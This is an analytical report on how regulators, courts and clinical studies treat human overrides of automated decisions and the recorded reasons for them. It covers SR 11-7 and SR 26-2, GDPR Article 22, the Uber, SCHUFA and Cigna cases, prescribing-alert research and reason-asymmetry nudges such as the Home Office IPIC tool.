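Until April 2026, US regulators also asked banks to analyse overrides, meaning any case in which staff used their expert judgement to ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. Banks were to "evaluate the reasons for overrides" and track how the overrides performed. The OCC (2011) issued this guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which numbered it SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

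SR 11-7 treated overrides mainly as evidence about the model. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved the model's performance, was often a sign that the model needed revision. The EDPS similarly advises institutions to deal with the risks of a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly before putting it into use. SR 11-7 did not expressly require staff to record a reason for each override, but a bank could hardly evaluate the reasons without a record of them.

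On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which does not contain the word "override". Its closest passages describe comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and using feedback from the model's users, and note that documentation can help a bank track exceptions. A bank could still analyse its overrides under these headings, but the guidance no longer calls for this.

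Neither the Federal Reserve nor the OCC explains the omission. It may simply result from shortening the guidance from 21 pages to 12. The agencies say the revision moves towards an approach that varies with a bank's size and the risk of its models.

The new guidance is also narrower. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as simple rule-based software. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices caused by poor model management.

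On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, so new guidance may follow.

US banks still have good reason to keep explanations, because SR 26-2 does not change how fair-lending examiners review overrides.

### The rules compared

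The table lists what each document requires or recommends. Only the AI Act and the Capital Requirements Regulation are binding law.

| Rule | Duty | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design systems so that overseers can override them; no reason required | Binding on providers of high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Build in automatic event logs; no reason required | Binding on providers of high-risk AI | Same as Article 14 |
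| AI Act, Article 26 | Assign competent overseers and keep automatic logs for at least six months; no reason required | Binding on deployers of high-risk AI | Same as Article 14 |
| Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 172(3) | Document overrides and the people responsible; analyse performance, including by person | Binding on banks that grade borrowers with their own models | Adopted June 2013 |
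| EBA guidelines | Record the size and reason of each override; monitor rates and results | Guidance that banks must make every effort to follow | November 2017 |
| ICO audit toolkit | Log overrides with reasons, and what reviewers considered | Guidance | Undated |
| EDPS checklist | Record and analyse all overrides; no reason specified | Voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions | May 2026 |
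| SR 11-7 | Evaluate the reasons for overrides and track their performance | Guidance, now withdrawn | April 2011 to April 2026 |
| SR 26-2 | Nothing specific to overrides | Guidance that examiners do not enforce | 17 April 2026 |

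## When do courts and regulators treat human review as real?

In Europe, the lawfulness of a decision can depend on whether a person really reviewed the case. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 still applies when human review is only nominal. If a caseworker signs off on every stopped payment without looking at the claim, the law treats the decision as solely automated.

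An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that meaningful human review before a decision means the decision is not solely automated, while review on request afterwards is one of the safeguards for decisions that are.

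*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that Dutch public bodies may use software to select people for checks without a specific law if they have dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and meaningful human intervention follows.

The UK has relaxed its version of the rule. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). Organisations may now generally make solely automated decisions if they tell people about them, let people make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention. But Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* notes that a general ban remains, with narrow exceptions, on solely automated decisions involving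 special category data, such as health records. An office that decides disability claims would therefore risk more from token human review than one that checks only income.

### Four versions of the test

Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, human review must be more than a "token gesture" and must be done by someone able to change the decision. The reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The organisation should record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, which describes the risks of a whole process. The guidelines do not call for a recorded reason in each case.

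In March 2025 the Dutch authority noted that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful, and it consulted on a practical tool based partly on these guidelines. Its draft groups the factors under people, technology, process and governance, and asks questions about each, such as whether reviewers can see information that the algorithm lacks. In one example, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated.

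Formal authority is not enough under the Dutch approach either. In another example from the draft, a manager immediately sees that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown the manager how to change it in the system. The regulator also asks how much time reviewers have, whether they must meet a daily quota, and whether they suffer for disagreeing with the algorithm. These questions are not a checklist, because different processes need different safeguards. The regulator published the final guidance in July 2025. Its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), confirms that a decision with meaningful intervention falls outside Article 22.

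In the UK, Article 22A now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says that the regulator's guidance had long required involvement to be active, and that Parliament has now made this explicit. Under the ICO's draft guidance, reviewers should have the training to understand a system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because it happens before any decision about a particular person. The official who set the benefits office's income limit is therefore not a reviewer of the claims that the software later checks against it.

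The UK guidance does not appear to be final yet. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Organisations therefore have only a draft explanation of "meaningful" to help them apply the binding definition in the statute.

The draft may also exclude some simple software. Inside Privacy reports that systems that only apply rules a person has already set, such as declining a type of payment card, do not make "decisions" in the ICO's sense. A broad reading could exclude the benefits office's income check, although losing a benefit matters far more than having to use another card. The Dutch authority does cover rule-based algorithms. It considers meaningful review generally easier to organise for them than for machine learning, where the link between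 input and output is harder to follow.

California has the most concrete definition. Its regulations apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision, for example about a loan, a home or a job, "without human involvement". As quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer to do or have three things:

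- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A business that fails any of these conditions must assess the risks of the technology, notify people before using it, explain on request how it reached the decision and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

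An earlier draft of the definition also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed this to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" them, partly to match other jurisdictions and simplify compliance, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Some commenters warned that companies would now add a minimal human step to escape the rules, as they said businesses had done under New York City's law on hiring algorithms. They wanted the text to require enough time and resources for each review. Business commenters objected that "relevant" information was too vague. They wanted the definition to require only that a reviewer be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, not that the reviewer check each result.

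The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected both requests. In its replies, collected in *FSOR Appendix B*, it calls the definition a "performance-based standard" and states that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage". It also interprets the duty to analyse an output as already including the necessary time and resources. On this reading, a business would have to show that its staff analysed the cases, and a job description giving them the power to override would not be enough.

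| Test | What makes review count | Is a rationale part of the test? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision; attention to all relevant data | No | Guidance in force |
| Dutch guidance | Depends on people, technology, process and governance | No, but the draft says training should enable staff to justify overrides and acceptances | Final since July 2025 |
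| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "Meaningful human involvement" | No, but the ICO's separate audit toolkit asks for reasons | Statute in force; guidance still a draft |
| California | Understanding, analysis and authority | No | In force; businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |

A rationale can still be evidence that a review took place. In 2019 the ICO warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and could not show they had genuinely assessed its outputs (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). A high acceptance rate alone would not meet this description, since reviewers should usually agree with a good system. The benefits office accepts 98% of its software's recommendations, so it would need other evidence that its caseworkers assess them. Specific rationales would help, but only if the caseworkers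 also wrote them for acceptances.

### Uber and Ola drivers

The best-known court rulings on this question concern ride-hailing. Uber closed the accounts of drivers from the UK and Portugal over alleged fraud, and the drivers sued in Amsterdam, where its European business has its headquarters. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that a specialist team had investigated and made the decisions. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it on 4 April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was much more than a symbolic act.

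Uber lost this point because it could not show what its staff had done. A rationale for each driver, written on the day of the decision, could well have changed the result if it had identified the suspicious trips and explained why the reviewer ruled out an innocent cause. A note saying "fraud confirmed after manual review" would probably have made no difference, because it only repeats the claim Uber had to prove.

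The same court ruled on a similar company, Ola, on the same day. Drivers wanted to know how Ola's software assessed them, and the court ordered the company to explain, among other things, the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used to allocate rides. Recording better reasons could not have helped Ola here, because software matches drivers with passengers in seconds and no employee considers each match.

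### Scores that settle the outcome

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the score, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

The court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. A Dutch government letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025) summarises the ruling as meaning that Article 22 applies if the outcome depends mainly on the score, even if a person takes the final decision. On this point, the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

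This makes it harder for an organisation to rely on the last human step. Suppose 200 loan applicants have the same low score, and 60 of them have secure jobs and no debts. If a bank refuses all 200, it will struggle to show that anything except the score mattered, even if every file contains a paragraph about the applicant's job and debts. It has much better evidence if it approves most of the 60, and its recorded reasons can explain why it treated them differently from the other 140.

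A lender's rationale would therefore probably not have changed the SCHUFA ruling unless lenders had also departed from the score more often. SCHUFA would also have struggled to produce any rationales, because they would have been in the lenders' files.

The Dutch authority considered the judgment when it advised on selecting people for checks. Its position is compatible with the judgment if the selection only opens an investigation and the investigator then decides on the facts. That position would be hard to defend if nearly everyone the software selected lost their benefit only because it had selected them.

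### Recruitment in the UK

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke with more than 30 employers about tools that filter CVs or score applicants. Many employers described their tools as decision support. In findings published on 31 March 2026, the ICO concluded that the tools were often making significant decisions about candidates without meaningful human involvement.

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the finding more cautiously, saying that many employers were "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. The employers took part voluntarily, so the findings do not show how common the problem is across the UK. They are also general findings rather than rulings against particular companies. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft that accompanies the new guidance, also refers to evidence that organisations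 implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

An employer that looks only at the end of its hiring process can easily overlook rejections that no human reviewed. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and hires one person. The recruiter may study those 50 carefully and write an excellent rationale for each, but the software alone rejected the other 950.

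Giving reasons for the shortlist would not change the ICO's conclusion about those 950 people. To change it, the employer would need someone with the power to reinstate candidates to review the rejections before they took effect. If that is impractical, the employer can treat the rejections as automated decisions and provide the safeguards. UK law now generally allows this as long as no special category data is involved.

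### Jobseekers in Poland

Poland's job centres had a human reviewer for every case, but the reviewers almost never changed the software's result. From 2014, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on an interview, and the profile determined what kinds of help they could receive. Staff could change the profile, but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that obtained official figures.

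The Dutch authority, drawing on interviews by the sociologists Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zielenska, attributes this low override rate to staff's fear of being punished for errors. A handbook told staff that the system recorded every change, including corrections to data. One adviser from the pilot recalled a trainer warning them not to correct profiles because "the Ministry will check it" and they would "have to explain themselves". The low rate could also mean that the profiles were nearly always right.

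In this case, the prospect of giving reasons seems to have made the review less meaningful. Requiring staff to explain each override would probably have lowered the override rate further. (IPIC, a UK tool for prioritising immigration cases, raises a similar concern.) Requiring a short explanation for acceptances too would at least have removed this incentive to agree, although staff would still have feared the ministry's reaction to an override.

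Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the country's profiling scheme in 2018 because the government had set the criteria in a ministerial regulation instead of an act of parliament. The objection would have applied even if staff had reviewed every profile carefully and recorded a rationale. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

The Dutch authority cites a 2023 Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. The training in Poland seems to have encouraged reviewers to accept such results uncritically.

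### Bulk denials at Cigna

Doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, allegedly approved software's recommendations in batches. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes a system called PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the test or treatment. If it is not, the system recommends refusing payment, and a doctor signs the refusal. According to internal records ProPublica obtained, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors did not open patients' files.

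Cigna disputes this account. It says the system uses simple matching rather than AI, covers mostly low-cost tests and speeds up payment to doctors. It also points out that the review takes place after treatment, so a refusal does not deny anyone care. Some patients do then have to pay the bill themselves.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. They argue that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that signing a batch of refusals does not fulfil that promise. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a US court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

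The suit depends on the insurance plans and on US and state insurance law, so the data protection tests do not apply directly. California's new definition probably would not cover a similar dispute, because the agency removed insurance from its list of significant decisions. But the central question, whether a doctor who signs a refusal has decided anything, is much the same.

Writing a reason for each refusal could have changed the outcome for patients, mainly by making the alleged practice too slow. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If doctors had spent even 30 seconds writing each reason, they would have needed 2,500 hours, not counting time to read the files. Cigna would have had to employ many more reviewers or refuse fewer claims.

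That effect depends on the doctors writing the reasons themselves. If the software had filled in "diagnosis does not support this test" and let a doctor sign 50 refusals at once, every file would have contained a rationale and the work would have taken no longer. The rationale might have been accurate, since it describes the mismatch the software found, but it would not show that a doctor had considered whether the patient needed the test for a reason missing from the list.

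## Do the recorded reasons hold up when checked?

The best evidence comes from prescribing alerts, because clinicians must often give a reason for overriding one and the patient's chart shows what happened next. These alerts appear while a clinician is ordering a drug and warn, for example, that it could cause bleeding if combined with another drug the patient takes. The clinician can cancel the order or override the alert, usually by picking a reason from a menu. Researchers can later check that reason against the chart, which should contain an order for a blood test if the clinician promised one.

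Clinicians override most of these alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Recent figures are higher. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, report that clinicians at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023.

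### What the charts showed in Boston

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) checked the reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts about drug combinations likely to cause serious injury. The alerts appeared from 2009 to 2011 at 36 primary care practices in the Partners HealthCare group. The group had already removed many unimportant alerts, and clinicians overrode 14,966 of the remaining 24,849, or 60%. To override an alert, a clinician had to choose at least one of five reason codes.

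The researchers ranked clinicians who had received at least 20 alerts by override rate, then drew eight overrides at random from each of the top 62, for a total of 496. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 158 of these inappropriate, most often because the drug combination could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or another serious reaction. A pharmacist then checked the clinicians' reasons for the other 338 against the patients' charts.

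| Reason chosen | Overrides | Charts reviewed | What the pharmacist looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 218 | 121 | An order for the right test within a set time | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 84 | 35 | The recommended dose change, or monitoring and any change it called for | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 78 | Enough time on both drugs to show tolerance | 63 (81%) |
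| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 80 | A possible reason anywhere in the notes | 70 (88%) |

The remaining 36 overrides had a typed explanation, a combination of codes, or the code "no reasonable alternatives". The pharmacist found what the recorded reason called for in 214 of the 338 charts (63%).

Of the recorded reasons, promises to monitor held up least often. In 78 of 121 cases, the clinician did not order the test within the time allowed, which ranged from three days for methotrexate to 12 weeks for lithium. Some patients may have had the test outside the hospital group, where it would not appear in the chart, but this probably does not explain most of the 78.

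Staff physicians took the action their recorded reason called for in 67 of 143 cases (47%), compared with 147 of 195 (75%) for everyone else in the sample, including nurses, medical assistants and doctors in training. Slight and colleagues did not establish why the rates differed.

These rates come from only 62 of the practices' 1,718 prescribers, the ones who overrode most often. These prescribers may have been more careless than their colleagues, or they may have had more patients who needed risky combinations. Each contributed eight overrides to the sample, however many they had made. The study is strong evidence that clinicians can make many promises they don't keep, but it can't show how common this is among all the prescribers.

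### Four ways a reason can fail

A rationale can be missing, generic, untrue, or true but not followed through. The table applies these failures to the invented benefits office.

| Failure | Example | How an auditor can detect it | Form design that encourages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | An empty field | Read the rationale | An optional field, or one that accepts a blank space |
| Generic | "Caseworker approved the change" | Read the rationale | Codes that contain no facts about the case |
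| Untrue | "Payslip shows lower income", when the payslip shows no such thing | Compare the rationale with the file | A default code, or a menu without the real reason |
| Not followed through | "Will ask the employer to correct the feed", but nobody does | Look for the later action | A code that promises an action without starting it |

An auditor who reads only the rationales can find missing and generic reasons but will miss most other faults. In Boston, such an auditor would have passed all 121 promises to monitor.

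### Missing and generic reasons

People often leave the reason field empty when it is optional. For *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected data on drug interaction alerts in 2016 from ten US healthcare organisations. Two organisations required a reason and received one for every override. At the other eight, clinicians gave a reason for between 8% and 82% of overrides.

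Menu length doesn't fully explain this variation. One organisation offered 100 reasons, and its clinicians chose a reason from the menu for 12% of their overrides. At two organisations that each offered only three reasons, the figures were 8% and 82%.

A compulsory reason field may still contain nothing useful. At six US Veterans Affairs medical centres in 2003 and 2004, prescribers had to type a reason before overriding a critical drug interaction alert. In *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007) found no reason for 53% of these overrides, probably because the software accepted a press of the space bar or the enter key as an answer.

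The prescribers' comments went to pharmacists, who had to decide whether the drugs were safe to dispense. Grizzle and colleagues rated a comment as useful if it made clear that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had taken steps to reduce the risk. Only 20% of the critical overrides had a useful comment, and only about 43% of those with some text did. "Patient has been taking combination" did not count as useful, because the pharmacist would still have had to ask whether the patient had tolerated it.

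An override coded "other" may have no recorded reason. In Boston, clinicians chose "other" for 98 overrides and were supposed to add details, but they left the text box blank for 80 of them. A count of completed code fields would have included all 80 as overrides with a reason.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4,231,743 alerts that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode between June 2015 and December 2017. The most common choice, at 43.4%, was the generic "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. Staff selected no reason for another 37.7%.

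No other option on that menu, such as "physician clinical judgement" or "physician reviewed drug interaction", gave a fact about the patient either. Staff had to type facts such as "patient has taken both drugs safely for a year". They entered free text for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Time pressure probably contributed. The two hospitals averaged about 4,500 overrides a day, so ten seconds per reason would have taken more than 12 hours of staff time daily. The study recommends removing the option to select no reason. But unless the hospitals also reduced alerts and improved the codes, many staff would probably choose "physician approved override" instead.

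### Untrue reasons

A specific reason is easier to test. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides in the Intensive Care Unit* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) examined 93 cases in which clinicians had overridden an alert and given "inaccurate warning" as the reason. Two reviewers checked each case against the patient's chart and judged the override appropriate in 40 of 48 allergy cases and 21 of 30 dose cases, but in none of the 15 drug-interaction cases, where the alerts had correctly warned of a possible harm.

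The clinicians may have meant that the risk was acceptable because intensive care staff watch patients closely. That could be a reasonable view, but it differs from saying the warning was wrong. They couldn't clarify because the software did not allow a comment alongside a code. They also seem to have chosen the code deliberately, since it accounted for only 1% of overrides in those units.

Other clinicians choose codes with less thought. In informal conversations, physicians in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. The two codes with the words "take precautions" made up 57.6% of override reasons there. One of them began "Interaction noted", even though the alerts were for allergies.

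Many of the Alabama clinicians could probably have given a better reason. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the same drug, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Earlier use is more informative than a promise of unspecified precautions, though it does not prove that the patient tolerated the drug. But the nine override reasons that Masud and colleagues list do not include prior tolerance.

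Menus can also offer reasons that have nothing to do with the alert. Seven of the ten organisations Wright and colleagues studied had such reasons in their menus, often because they used one menu for every kind of medication alert. Clinicians chose an irrelevant reason 84,911 times. For example, "Patient is NOT pregnant" may well be true, but it does not explain why two interacting drugs are safe together. Some organisations could not fix this themselves because their software did not allow a separate menu for each type of alert.

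Shorter menus tailored to each alert should help. Rehr and colleagues cite earlier research in which customised reasons raised the rate of appropriate responses by about 12%. A tailored menu makes choosing an accurate reason as quick as choosing the first item, though clinicians can still choose the first item to save time.

Software can attach a true reason to the wrong decision. At the Veterans Affairs centres, a prescriber who triggered several alerts in one session had to write only one comment, which the software recorded for every alert. A comment such as "will check potassium next week" could therefore appear beside a drug interaction that has no effect on potassium.

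### Promises without follow-through

At the ten US organisations, the most common category of reason was a promise, "will monitor or take precautions", which made up 795,990 of about 2 million recorded reasons. In almost every case, choosing it only logged the clinician's intention. Only one organisation had alerts that let clinicians order the precaution directly, and only for a few interactions. At the others, clinicians had to finish the prescription and then remember to order the test separately.

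In some systems, clinicians had to record an action they had not yet taken. If a new drug interacted with an old one, the safest choice might be to stop the old drug, but clinicians could not always do this from the alert. They then had to override it, pick "will stop other drug", and find and cancel the old prescription separately, a step they could miss. "Defer to pharmacist" carried a similar risk, because the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist that the decision was now theirs.

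Wright and colleagues recommend putting the relevant orders inside the alert, so that a clinician who promises an extra blood test can order it immediately. They also suggest requiring a clinician who defers to a colleague to name that colleague, who would then have to approve the order. Similarly, the benefits office's software could create a dated task whenever a caseworker promises to contact an employer.

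An order button does not ensure follow-through if the alert appears at the wrong moment. The blood-pressure alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* offered doctors ready-made orders for a drug and a blood test. It appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart, often before they had spoken to the patient. Doctors placed the blood-test order in 28.2% of alerts but signed only about a third of the orders they placed. An auditor checking follow-through should therefore look for a signed order or, better, a test result.

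The timing also affected the reasons. Four of the five codes stood for a promise to do something later, such as review the chart, and doctors chose one of these in 89% of overrides. That may have been the only honest answer so early in the visit. One doctor commented, "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

Doctors could choose "remind me next visit" instead of giving a reason. They did so 182 times, and in 18 of those cases they put off the alert again at a later visit. Some may have needed more time, and others may have wanted to avoid explaining themselves.

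### Good decisions with poor records

A clinician may have had a reason for an override even if the reason field is empty. In Boston, the pharmacist found a possible reason in 70 of the 80 charts where the clinician had chosen "other" and written nothing. In 47 of the 80, the patient had previously been prescribed both drugs. However, the charts don't show whether the clinicians had these reasons in mind when they overrode the alerts.

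Doctors can also make sound decisions without filling in a form. An emergency department in Seoul showed alerts beside the order and did not ask for reasons. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed the records behind 382 of these alerts and judged the doctor's response appropriate in 353, or 92.4%. The lack of a recorded reason left them unable to decide in only six cases.

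However, that result mostly reflects poor alerts. Only 28 of the 382 were relevant to the patient's condition, and doctors responded inappropriately to 15 of those 28. The researchers chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so irrelevant ones were probably overrepresented. Still, a doctor who ignored every alert would have been right most of the time, so an overall success rate could hide poor decisions in the few cases where the alert was relevant.

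Park and colleagues also found that the software's log missed many overrides, which would mislead an auditor who relied on it. The log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, but many doctors had withdrawn the order and entered the same one again within 48 hours. After counting these cases, the researchers classified 355 alerts as overridden.

The Saudi hospitals show a similar gap between decisions and records. Two clinical pharmacists judged 244 of 307 sampled overrides (79%) appropriate, even though the menu offered almost no useful reasons. The share varied by alert type, and for new drug allergies they judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate. The 79% does not estimate the rate across the hospitals, because the sample included roughly equal numbers of most alert types, while duplicate-drug alerts made up almost 80% of all alerts.

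In the review by Poly and colleagues, the share of overrides that researchers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions alone. The studies covered different alerts and used their own criteria, and the 0% comes from the 15 "inaccurate warning" cases. An override may be judged appropriate even though its recorded reason does not hold up. All 121 promises to monitor in the Boston chart review came from overrides that the panel had judged appropriate, including the 78 where the clinician did not order the test in time.

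The pattern of overrides can reveal a reason nobody wrote down. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them process these drugs slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% for other patients, which suggests they took the patient's history into account. In Alabama, the override rate was 98.9% for patients who had received the drug before and 98.8% for those with no record of it, so prior use seems to have made almost no difference there.

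Recorded reasons held up much better at University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium. To override an alert about a very severe drug interaction, a doctor must type a reason and confirm it with a password. Pharmacists review these reasons daily, except on Sundays, and contact the doctor if they see a problem. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) reports that pharmacists reviewed 14,320 reasons over two years and recommended a change in 453 cases, or 3.2%. Doctors accepted 79.2% of these recommendations.

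Many of the Leuven reasons were easy to check. More than half of those reviewed concerned two blood thinners, and doctors mostly wrote that the patient was not taking both at once. The software raised an alert if the prescriptions fell within seven days of each other, even if one drug had replaced the other. Among 8,159 such overrides, pharmacists found 88 (1.1%) where the patient's prescriptions overlapped, and doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice every time.

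The 3.2% does not directly measure how many reasons were false, because a pharmacist might take no action if the interaction seemed harmless, even when the doctor's explanation was wrong. But the pharmacists read the reasons while patients were under the hospital's care, so they could correct the problems they found. The researchers in Boston read the charts long after the promised tests were due.

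## Does asking for reasons only on disagreement push people to agree?

If reviewers must write a reason to override the software but can accept its decision with one click, disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. An organisation that asks for reasons so that it can record its reviewers' judgement may therefore discourage them from using that judgement. The size of this effect depends on how long a reason takes to write, how busy the reviewers are and how much they care about getting a case right.

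### The cost of disagreeing

Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office reviews 60 recommendations in a seven-hour day, which allows seven minutes for each, and a good rationale takes six minutes to write. If the caseworker overrides ten recommendations, writing the rationales takes an hour and leaves six minutes to review each case. A colleague who accepts every recommendation has the full seven minutes for each case.

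Suppose the caseworker would give up 20 minutes to turn a wrong decision into a right one, and considers a wrong override as bad as a wrong acceptance. If they think a recommendation has a 60% chance of being wrong, overriding it has a 60% chance of being right and accepting it has a 40% chance. That 20-point advantage is worth four minutes, but writing the rationale for an override takes six, so they accept a recommendation they believe is probably wrong.

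More generally, let *p* be the caseworker's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and *B* the number of minutes they would give up for a right decision. Let *c*ₒ and *c*ₐ be the minutes it takes to explain an override and an acceptance. The caseworker overrides if (2*p* − 1)*B* is greater than *c*ₒ − *c*ₐ, which means that

*p* > ½ + (*c*ₒ − *c*ₐ) / 2*B*.

If caseworkers must spend six minutes writing a reason when they override the software but no time explaining when they accept its decision, they have to be more than 65% sure that the software is wrong before overriding it. If both choices took six minutes to explain, the threshold would be 50%, because only the difference in writing time matters.

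Suppose that in one quarter the office's caseworkers are 80% sure that 400 recommendations are wrong and 60% sure about another 300, and that these estimates are accurate. They override the 400 and accept the 300, of which 180 are wrong. If they had also overridden the 300, they would have corrected those 180 and made the other 120 wrong, a net gain of 60 right decisions. Writing the extra rationales would have taken 30 hours, or half an hour for each additional right decision, which seems a short time when the decision is whether to stop somebody's income.

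Real caseworkers don't do this calculation, and a conscientious one may value a right decision at far more than 20 minutes of their time. If they value it at two hours, the threshold falls to 52.5%, and the rule has little effect. It affects staff most when they are behind on a quota or doubt that anybody cares about the result.

A higher threshold can also be useful. If staff tend to override on a hunch, having to write down a reason may stop some of their worst overrides. But the same six minutes will deter a caseworker with a well-founded doubt that is hard to put into words.

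### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases its staff should act on next and what action to take. Its rules filter cases by their features and rank them by priority. A caseworker then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

Privacy International, a campaign group, complained about IPIC to the ICO on 18 August 2025. It had obtained user guides and other documents about the tool through freedom of information requests and from other organisations and lawyers. According to its summary of the complaint, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, caseworkers have to justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance.

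The group calls these features "design nudges" and argues that they discourage proper scrutiny. The different revision periods may matter as much as requiring a reason only for rejections. Caseworkers have more time to change a rejection to an acceptance than the reverse. An organisation worried about harm to migrants would probably want more time for reversing acceptances, since a mistaken acceptance can lead to enforcement action against someone.

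The menu of reasons for rejection includes "reason not listed". This option makes rejecting quicker, which weakens the nudge to agree, but like the code "other" on the hospitals' menus, it gives no facts about the case.

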